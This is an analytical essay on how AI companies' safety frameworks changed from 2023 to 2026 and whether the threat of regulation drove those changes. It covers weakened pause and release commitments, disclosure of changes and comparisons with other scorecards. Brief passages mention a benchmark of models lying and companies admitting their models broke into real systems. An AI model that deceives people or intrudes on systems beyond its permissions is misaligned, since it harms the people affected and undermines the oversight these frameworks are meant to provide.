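Several companies removed numbers that would have shown whether a model had crossed a threshold. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research had been progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from the pace of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 of its framework mentions only substantial acceleration from historical rates, although the company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. xAI had promised not to release a model that lied at least half the time on a test called MASK, which was a very lenient limit but one that an outsider could check. In June 2026 it replaced this limit with a general promise to decide whether each risk is acceptable.

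Four companies also loosened their commitments on dangerous models, and three of them now have obligations that depend partly on what their rivals do. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Meta dropped its rule against releasing a "high" risk model and now allows release if it has strong evidence that its safeguards would withstand attacks and bring the risk down to moderate. OpenAI may now adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones, and Google DeepMind may consider whether its model adds much to the risk from competitors' models.

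Commitments on outside checks, such as evaluations by other organisations and access for governments, changed least often. They account for 20 of the 480 material changes, compared with 86 for rules on internal governance. One important change was to OpenAI's promise to continue giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing. OpenAI now treats outside evaluation as something it may choose to arrange, and it didn't include this change in its list of twelve.

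### Did companies hide the weakenings?

Companies published some account of what had changed, such as a changelog or a blog post, with eight of the twelve revisions. Zhu sorted the 392 material changes in those eight revisions into three groups. The companies announced 140 clearly enough for a reader to know what had changed and in which direction. They partly announced 134, for instance by naming the kind of commitment but not how it had changed, and left out 118.

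In the middle group, for example, Microsoft wrote in its changelog that it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", but not that reviews would be half as frequent.

Companies seem about equally likely to leave weakenings and strengthenings unannounced, but more likely to be vague about weakenings. They left out 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings altogether. If partly announced changes also count as unannounced, the figures rise to 70% and 52%. That gap fits the suspicion that companies advertise improvements and play down weakenings. Zhu doesn't claim that they do so on purpose, and the people who write changelogs may just be more interested in what they have added.

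A longer account of the changes doesn't help much. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 and still left out 27 of its 86 material changes. A redline, which marks every edit, is more useful, though readers still have to work out which edits matter. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions, but not for version 3.0.

Zhu left those five revisions out of the main count because a redline shows every change, so none was unannounced. The totals also omit some small improvements as a result. Version 3.2, for example, let Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, request outside reviews of Risk Reports. As a check, Zhu traced one of the five revisions, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found that four commitments became weaker, none became stronger and one was new. Including the others would therefore probably not have changed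 the overall picture.

### How far to trust the coding

Language models did much of the coding. A Claude model made the first pass, and Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 entries individually and spot-checked 45 of the rest. The same model later coded everything three more times without seeing the earlier results. Zhu measured agreement with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

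An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha across the three runs was 0.90 or above for whether a change was material and for its direction, but only 0.76 to 0.80 for whether a company had announced a change.

The runs disagreed with Zhu's codes often enough that Zhu re-examined 249 entries. Fresh copies of the model then coded those entries blind, and Zhu changed another 37 as a result. Two other Claude models also coded a sample of fifty entries. They agreed with Zhu almost perfectly on materiality and direction, but agreement on announcements was only about 0.6, below the 0.667 minimum that Krippendorff recommends for even tentative conclusions.

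The finding that most changes were weakenings is therefore much firmer than the finding about announcements. But Zhu was the only human who coded the changes, and also wrote the rules and settled the disagreements. The models that coded them were all from one Anthropic family, so they may make the same errors. Anthropic's policy supplies two of the twelve revisions, but there is no sign of bias in its favour. Zhu and the models coded 88% of the changes to Anthropic's existing commitments as weakenings, well above the average.

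### Big changes and small ones

A more serious limitation is that every change has the same weight. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause training counted as much as Microsoft's decision to review its framework less often. A framework that lost its most important rule but gained ten minor ones could therefore appear to have become stronger.

How additions are counted matters just as much. The 75% figure leaves them out, which makes sense for judging whether companies keep their promises. But additions should count for something when judging whether the whole framework became stronger. If each addition counts as much as a strengthening, 48% of all material changes made the frameworks weaker. That share depends heavily on Meta, which added 57 commitments in one revision. Without Meta, it is 55%.

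Nobody has established how much each commitment should count, and any set of weights would be open to dispute. The invented example below shows how much the weights can matter. A company drops one rule that would stop a dangerous release, makes one testing rule stricter and adds three reporting rules.

| Weight of the release rule | Weight of each other rule | Net change in strength |
|---|---|---|
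| 1 | 1 | +3 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | −6 |

Anthropic's version 3.0 is one such case. It is a large weakening if judged mainly by whether the company will stop, but arguably an improvement if judged mainly by what the public can find out. The first standard is a better measure of framework strength, because a promise to report a danger binds a company less than a promise to act on it. By that standard, the frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened in the part that matters most, even as other parts grew longer.

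### Scores for the frameworks as a whole

*Silent Revision* measures how frameworks changed, not their initial quality. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%.

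These scores are low partly because the standard is demanding. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a young industry can't be expected to match practices that other industries have developed over decades. They therefore also calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best practice among the twelve companies on every criterion. That is three times the median, so companies could do much better by copying each other's practices.

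The gap was widest for governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. The best practices would have scored 75%, but the median score was 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audits, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure it. Many wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause, which gives outsiders few firm commitments to hold them to.

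Anthropic's framework could score high even after many weakenings, because it started with more commitments. The score is also for a text that Anthropic replaced two months after the study came out. The replacement, Version 3.0, might score lower on mitigation and higher on transparency.

The *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, covers much more than frameworks. Stelling and colleagues describe an edition in which a panel of experts used 33 indicators in six areas to grade what companies do and disclose as well as what they promise. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, while Meta and xAI each got a D. A company's grade can rise because it published more test results, even if its framework became weaker. The indicators have also changed between editions, so a change in grade may not reflect a change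 in safety.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, searched for public evidence that sixteen companies had kept the pledges that companies began making to the Biden administration in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was just over half. The average for protecting model weights from theft was only 17%. Security may have been better than that score suggests, since a company has good reasons not to tell potential thieves how it protects its models. Because the study counts only public evidence, a low score could mean either that a company broke its pledges or that it kept them without showing the public.

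| Measure | What it examines | What can raise a company's result without making it safer |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu | How a framework's text changed | Starting with vague commitments that leave little to weaken |
| Stelling and colleagues | A framework's text at one time | Adding commitments that the company won't follow |
| *AI Safety Index* | Promises, practice and disclosure together | Publishing more about existing practice |
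| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence that companies kept their 2023 pledges | Publishing evidence that a company had previously kept private |

Zhu's study is the most useful of these for testing whether the threat of regulation makes frameworks stronger, because it follows the same commitments over time. The others each cover a single point in time, and they used different criteria on different companies, so nobody can combine them to show a trend.

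### When a company does more or less than its text

A framework can look stricter than the company's behaviour. Anthropic's first framework required tests every three months, and Anthropic later admitted that it had once been three days late. It also admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities, and that the tests in one area had not been designed to leave the promised safety margin. The next version extended the interval to six months and dropped the fixed margin, which made the text weaker but closer to the company's practice.

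A more serious lapse came to light in August 2026. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic ran without its biological-weapons filters for eleven months, in 133 million exchanges with contractors. No score based on the text of its framework could have detected this. Anthropic disclosed the lapse in one of the Risk Reports that version 3.0 introduced, which is some evidence that the new reporting commitments are worth having.

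A company can also do more than its framework requires. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could catch up. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause nine months earlier. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that the company had also begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. This was a voluntary commitment outside its framework. Amodei hoped to formalise such steps over time, but until then a count of changes to the framework will not include them.

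Some changes are in other documents, such as Anthropic's compliance framework and the *Frontier Governance Framework* that OpenAI published in May 2026 alongside its older framework. Zhu checked such documents for commitments that had moved into them, but did not count new ones. If fear of regulation made companies stricter in the unredacted frameworks they give the EU's AI Office, none of these measures would show it.

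## Whether the frameworks followed the threat

Safety frameworks followed the threat of regulation only loosely. OpenAI weakened its framework about six months after SB 1047 failed, which fits the idea that frameworks weaken when the threat recedes. But seven companies published their first frameworks in February 2025, when the threat from American law was close to its lowest. After the threat returned in 2026, xAI and Naver mostly loosened their frameworks.

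### How serious the threat was in each period

The table roughly rates each of the five parts of the threat of new American rules. "High" always means that the part made the threat more serious, so durability is high when the rule was unlikely to be overridden. The framework dates come from Zhu.

| Period | Likelihood | Strictness | Timing | Enforcement | Durability | Framework versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
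| May 2023 to January 2024 | Low | High | Low | Low | Low | Anthropic 1.0; OpenAI beta |
| February to September 2024 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Google DeepMind 1.0; Naver 2024; Magic 1.0 |
| October 2024 to June 2025 | Low | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Anthropic 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2; Google DeepMind 2.0; OpenAI 2; first frameworks from Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI |
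| July to December 2025 | High | Low | High | Medium | Medium | xAI August and December; Google DeepMind 3.0 |
| January to 7 April 2026 | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | Microsoft, second version; Anthropic 3.0 and 3.1; Meta 2 |
| 8 April to mid-July 2026 | Medium | High | High | Medium | Low | Google DeepMind 3.1; Anthropic 3.2, 3.3 and 3.4; xAI June; Naver 2.0 |
| Mid-July to early December 2026 | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | High | None in Zhu's collection |

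The licences Altman proposed in 2023 would have been very strict, but Congress never came close to creating them. SB 1047 was milder and much more likely to become law. After the veto, the strictest serious proposal was New York's original RAISE bill, and from May 2025 the House's moratorium could have made it unenforceable. In the second half of 2025 new state laws became nearly certain, but they were mild. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so it was no longer a threat, and little beyond it was in prospect until April.

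The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 took effect immediately, but its legal basis was weak and Trump kept changing his mind about regulation. After the July incidents, the main threat was a federal statute, which only the courts or a later Congress could undo.

The table omits European law because its likelihood barely changed after December 2023. Its duties began in August 2025, and fines became possible a year later. If European law had been the main influence on frameworks, they should have strengthened fairly steadily from mid-2025.

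### What the forecasting markets thought

Forecasting markets provide a check on the likelihood ratings. Before Newsom decided on SB 1047, the online discussion *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto SB1047?* asked why traders thought a veto so likely when the usual veto rate was about 15%. The bill's chances then fell. Around 20 September 2024, nine days before the veto, traders on the play-money site Manifold gave it a 23% chance of becoming law in *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?*, and 23% and 26% in two related questions.

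These odds are surprisingly low for a bill that had passed both houses comfortably, and they make the veto a weaker test of the threat explanation than it seems. In the toy example, a company that gave the law a 23% chance would choose a framework of strength 1.2 on a scale of 10, so the veto would have removed only a small incentive.

The prediction markets for 2026 had very little trading. In mid-May, Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* put the chance of a federal law with provisions such as a ban on releasing certain AI systems or limits on how companies train them at 28%. *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027* (Miller, 2026) reports that the chance was down to 13% by 30 May, after Trump had called off the signing of his voluntary order. Traders had staked only about $1,000 more since mid-May. Orrery's *The market moved* recorded a seven-point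 fall in one day on about $150 of trading.

A bill can also become law after traders in prediction markets give it a low chance. In June 2025, Manifold traders gave a New York AI safety bill a 24% chance of becoming law that year, and Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December. The ratings in the table are therefore based mainly on the history of the bills.

### Prediction 1: rising and falling with the threat

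No company published a new version of an existing framework before October 2024, so there are no revisions made during the SB 1047 debate to compare with later ones. The next table groups by period the twelve revisions that Zhu traced.

| Period | Threat from new American rules | Revisions traced | Material changes to existing commitments | Share that weakened them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 to June 2025 | Low | Anthropic 2.0; xAI second draft; OpenAI 2 | 90 | 87% |
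| July to December 2025 | Likely but mild | xAI August and December; Google DeepMind 3.0 | 54 | 65% |
| January to 7 April 2026 | Low | Microsoft; Anthropic 3.0; Meta 2 | 97 | 78% |
| 8 April to mid-July 2026 | Higher | Google DeepMind 3.1; xAI June; Naver 2.0 | 65 | 63% |

Weakenings made up 82% of the changes in the two periods of low threat and 64% in the other two, which fits the threat explanation. But three revisions by Anthropic and OpenAI account for the whole gap. Without them, the share in the low-threat periods is 55%, lower than in the other two.

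The result also depends on where the periods begin. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 on 17 April, ten days after Anthropic announced Mythos and before reports that the White House might vet new models, so it is very unlikely to have been a response to either. If version 3.1 is counted in the earlier period, the shares are 73% before and 71% after.

Anthropic's version 2.0 raises a similar problem for the threat explanation. It came out sixteen days after the SB 1047 veto, so Anthropic must have written most of it while the bill was pending. If so, Anthropic was loosening its framework when, under that explanation, it should have been strengthening it. Anthropic had by then said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, so it may not have felt threatened at all.

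OpenAI is a better test because it opposed SB 1047. It left its first framework unchanged throughout the debate over the bill and replaced it on 15 April 2025, less than three months after Trump revoked Biden's reporting order. Of the 32 material changes to existing commitments, 30 weakened them. Under one of these changes, made in a footnote, models derived from a less dangerous one will ordinarily need no extra safety measures. The timing fits the threat explanation, but this is a single case, and competition could also explain it.

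The other half of the prediction, that frameworks strengthen as the threat rises, has less support. In 2026, strengthenings outnumbered weakenings only in Meta's version 2 and Google DeepMind's version 3.1. Meta published its revision on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos, so neither company was responding to the renewed threat. xAI's version of 30 June and Naver's of 7 July came after the threat was renewed, and 71% of their changes were weakenings.

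Anthropic also made several small revisions that spring and summer. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to two thresholds, one for automating AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons, and to the rules for writing, redacting and reviewing its reports. None of these changes concerned hacking, the risk that had alarmed the government.

It is too early to call this part of the prediction wrong. Companies may need up to a year to respond to a threat, and Zhu's last framework dates from three months after the Mythos announcement.

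### Seven first frameworks in fifteen days

The number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve, according to Bengio and colleagues. Most of that increase came in about two weeks. Meta published its framework on 3 February, followed by the Emirati company G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Cohere, and finally Nvidia on 17 February. Trump had revoked Biden's order two weeks before Meta published.

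The deadline set at Seoul explains this burst much better than any law. All seven companies had promised to publish a framework before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February. European law can't explain why they published within days of one another, because the EU's duties would not apply for another six months and the Code of Practice was only a draft. Meta, the first of the seven to publish, later refused to sign the Code.

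The threat of the EU's AI Act may have contributed to the promise, which the companies made in May 2024, soon after the EU agreed the Act. California was also considering SB 1047 at the time, but that bill probably didn't contribute, since even Zoe Lofgren, who represents part of California in Congress, was surprised that summer by how quickly it moved.

The burst therefore shows that a public promise with a deadline can get companies to publish a framework even without a penalty for missing the deadline, although at least eight of the twenty companies that made the promise missed it. This weakens the claim that companies write frameworks only under threat. It does less to weaken the claim that strong frameworks need a threat, because xAI's first framework was only a draft and Cohere's framework later got the lowest score of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues assessed.

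### What Anthropic said about version 3.0

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and gave three reasons, including "an anti-regulatory political climate". No other developer has come as close to saying that the threat of binding rules affected the strength of its safety framework.

The other two reasons were technical. Anthropic had expected its tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but they didn't. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't prove that the risk was high, and a large laboratory trial was also inconclusive. One company might also be unable to provide some of the protections needed for more capable models. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the highest level of security for model weights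 was "currently not possible".

The political climate mattered to Anthropic because it wanted a law, whereas in the threat explanation a company fears a law and relaxes when it becomes unlikely. Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would help persuade governments to impose similar safeguards on everyone. Without a law, its promise to pause would bind Anthropic but not its competitors. In the current version of its policy, Anthropic calls this a collective action problem, though it adds that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

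The timing alone can't show whether Anthropic had stopped fearing regulation or had given up hope of it, because in both cases its framework would get weaker as regulation became less likely. Its support for SB 53 and its $20 million donation to a group that favours AI safeguards suggest that it had given up hope.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, gave politics a smaller role in explaining the revision. In his personal view, it mainly corrected design flaws, and it had been clear for some time that sufficient regulation was unlikely. He had been pushing for the change for about a year. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to have the required protections ready by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect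 would be similar.

Karnofsky had an interest in presenting his redesign as an improvement, and Anthropic had an interest in blaming politics, but his account explains the timing better than politics does. The political climate had been hostile to regulation since January 2025, yet Anthropic left its promise to pause in place when it revised the policy that May. By February 2026 its models were much closer to the thresholds at which keeping the promise would have been a heavy burden. Politics may still have contributed by making it harder to argue that the promise was worth keeping.

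### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic published version 3.0 in the same week that its dispute with the Pentagon peaked, which led some people to suspect that the government had pushed it into the change. After Anthropic refused to allow some military uses of its models, the Pentagon declared it a "supply chain risk", a label no American company had received before, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*.

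The timing was probably a coincidence. The promise to pause concerned future models and had nothing to do with the military uses in dispute. Anthropic did not give way on those uses, so dropping the promise would have been an odd way to placate the Pentagon. Karnofsky had also begun arguing for the revision about a year earlier.

Anthropic could probably afford to resist, since investors don't seem to have thought the label would do lasting damage. Astral Codex Ten reports that a contract tracking Anthropic's expected value when it goes public fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion, then recovered within a day or two. On Polymarket, the chance of the company reaching a $500 billion valuation in 2026 fell from 90% to 76%, then rose to 83%.

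### Prediction 2: the most exposed companies

SB 1047 would have been hardest on large developers that had no framework, so if the threat of binding rules drove companies to write frameworks, these developers should have hurried to write one in the summer of 2024. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI had none, and all four waited until the Seoul deadline. Google DeepMind, Naver and the start-up Magic published frameworks while the bill was under debate. But Google DeepMind published a few days before the Seoul summit and Naver less than a month after it, so the summit again seems the likelier reason for those two.

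The Code of Practice allows a second comparison, between the developers that signed its safety chapter and Meta, which refused. The table covers framework revisions since the Code came out in July 2025.

| | Signatories (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI) | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions traced | 7 | 1 |
| Share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them | 73% | 46% |
| Commitments added | 75 | 57 |

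Meta, which refused to sign, added almost as many commitments in one revision as the signatories did in seven. This looks like the reverse of the prediction, but the AI Act still applied to Meta, and having to show compliance by other means gave it good reason to write more down. SB 53 also applied to Meta from January 2026.

The comparison is also biased, because signatories send the AI Office a confidential framework that may contain more than the public one. Meta added a lot to its framework but also dropped its rule against releasing a "high" risk model, which is a serious loss. The evidence for this prediction is therefore weak for SB 1047 and ambiguous for the EU.

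### Prediction 3: the subjects the rules cover

Harmful manipulation is a good test of whether companies strengthen what a rule would require, because the EU's Code makes signatories assess it while SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves it out. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, seven weeks after the EU's duties began. Anthropic added risk tiers for it in March 2026, in the compliance framework it keeps apart from its main policy, according to the changelog that Zhu reproduces. Both additions match the Code and came after it, which is decent evidence that European rules affected what companies wrote.

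Commitments on outside checks followed the threat much less closely. SB 1047 would have required independent audits, as would early versions of the New York and California laws that eventually passed, yet companies changed these commitments less often than any other kind. Sometimes they weakened them as the threat grew. In July 2025, California legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53. On 20 August, while it was still in the bill, xAI published a framework without its earlier commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. The audits would not have started until 2030, so xAI had little reason to hurry. But if companies used their frameworks to make audits look unnecessary, xAI had a reason to keep that commitment while the bill was pending.

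Companies did volunteer audits in the autumn of 2026, though not in their frameworks. On 29 September six AI companies signed an accord with Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up one of its terms as "police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the audits are to be both internal and external, and that the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation.

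The accord largely fits the threat explanation, since the companies offered part of what the bills in Congress would require as those bills became more likely to pass. But it also came after several companies had admitted that their models had broken into real systems, so fear of another incident may have mattered as much as fear of a law.

Anthropic also took further steps outside its main policy. Amodei wrote in November that the company had begun following the principles he wanted Congress to enact, including by working with embedded evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes an October roadmap in which Anthropic planned to propose policies on the speed of AI development. Because Anthropic was asking for a law, these steps are little evidence of whether it feared one.

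### Prediction 4: drifting towards the legal minimum

Microsoft is the clearest example of a company moving to the legal minimum. In February 2026 it cut its framework reviews from twice a year to once, citing "regulatory obligations." SB 53 and the EU's Code both require only one review a year.

xAI moved towards the wording of the law. In June 2026 it replaced its numerical limit on how often a model may lie with "systemic risk acceptance criteria" that include "a margin of security". This is very close to the language of the Code, whose safety chapter xAI had signed. The new text may well suit the AI Office better, but outsiders can no longer check it against a number.

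Anthropic moved some commitments into its compliance framework. In version 2.2 of its main policy, it said it expected its security audits to include independent checks of its threat modelling and tests by renowned outside experts. Zhu found that the nearest equivalent is now a much less specific mention of independent reviews in the compliance framework.

The small fall in the share of weakenings after SB 53 took effect, from 78% to 72%, is harder to interpret. Anthropic's version 3.0 accounts for nearly half of the later weakenings, and without it the later share is 60% (61 of 102). Removing all of Anthropic's revisions from both periods, which is a fairer comparison, gives 76% before and 60% after.

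The prediction was that weak frameworks would improve after a law passed, while strong ones would stop improving or get worse. Anthropic fits, because it had the highest-scoring framework in December 2025 and then weakened it more than any other company weakened its own. Google DeepMind and Meta made more changes that strengthened their frameworks than changes that weakened them in the spring of 2026, which also fits if their frameworks had fallen short of the new rules. xAI doesn't fit, because its framework was already sparse and became less specific. Anthropic's largest change was to its promise to pause, which SB 53 never required, so the law permitted the change but doesn't explain why Anthropic made it.

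### Prediction 5: the threat of preemption

Anthropic weakened its voluntary policy in version 3.0 but kept publishing the separate framework that California required. This looks like what a company would do if it expected Congress to override state laws. Trump had signed an order against those laws in December 2025, and Congress was still considering whether to override them.

But the chance of preemption was probably too small to cause such a large change. In late March 2026, a few traders on Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* put it at 24%. In the earlier example, a company keeps its framework at strength 3 because it fears a stricter state bill. A 24% chance that Congress will override the bill lowers the best strength to only about 2.3. The market also counted federal laws that would replace state rules with strict national ones, so the chance that developers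 would escape regulation was even lower. Anthropic had also given money to a group that opposed preemption.

xAI responded in the opposite way to the prediction. It published a revision on 30 December 2025, less than three weeks after Trump's order, in which it strengthened three commitments, weakened one and added five. Fear of SB 53, due to take effect two days later, is a better explanation for that revision than hope of preemption. The moratorium of 2025 is no better as a test, because the only revision anyone published while it was before Congress was Anthropic's small version 2.2.

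### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

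There is a sensible argument for such a clause. If a rival releases an unfiltered model that helps amateurs make biological weapons, people who want that help will use the rival's model, so OpenAI's filters will prevent less harm while still blocking some legitimate research. But a company under commercial pressure will find it easy to conclude that lowering its safeguards won't add much risk.

The clause is direct evidence that competition shapes frameworks, because a rival's behaviour triggers it. It is also compatible with the threat explanation. If a strict law made every developer adopt similar safeguards, OpenAI would rarely need the clause, so it is most useful when no such law is coming. No such law was coming in April 2025. This was still largely true when Google DeepMind gave itself permission to consider its rivals' risks that September, since SB 53 and the EU's Code let each company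 choose its own safeguards.

Competition can't explain everything, though, because companies didn't simply copy their rivals' retreats. After Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, the next large rivals to revise their frameworks were Meta and Google DeepMind, and their revisions contained more strengthenings than weakenings. Both companies had probably done most of the work on them before Anthropic's announcement, but Google DeepMind had more than seven weeks afterward to reconsider.

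### Cost, learning and reputation

Anthropic and OpenAI retreated furthest because their promises had become harder to keep. About 89% of their changes to existing commitments weakened them, compared with 62% at the other five companies. The two were among the first to build models that approached the thresholds in their own frameworks. Anthropic's experience also suggests that the risk of having to stop mattered more than the work of adding safeguards. It met its requirements for filters against biological weapons in May 2025 and considered the burden reasonable. Nine months later, it gave up promises about future models that might have forced it to stop.

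Google DeepMind is a partial exception. It too had some of the most capable models, and 74% of the changes in version 3.0 of its framework weakened it, but only 38% of those in version 3.1 did. A company whose costs were rising might have been expected to keep weakening its framework.

Companies certainly changed their frameworks partly because of what they learned. Anthropic found that its tests couldn't determine whether a model was dangerous, and no change in the law would have fixed that. But learning should have led companies to tighten some rules as well as relax others, and they relaxed three for every one they tightened. They may have made the first rules too strict, as Karnofsky believes Anthropic did. Even so, learning doesn't explain why Google DeepMind replaced a numerical threshold with a vaguer one.

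Reputation best explains why so many frameworks exist. Amodei calls one form of this pressure the "Race to the Top". When people choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's, and seven more companies met or narrowly missed a deadline that carried no penalty.

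Reputation gives a company less reason to keep a framework strong, because few outsiders compare one version with the next. Zhu found that in seven of the eight revisions that came with a public explanation, the company identified the changes that strengthened its framework more fully than those that weakened it. Companies that want credit for their promises would probably do this whether or not they feared a law.
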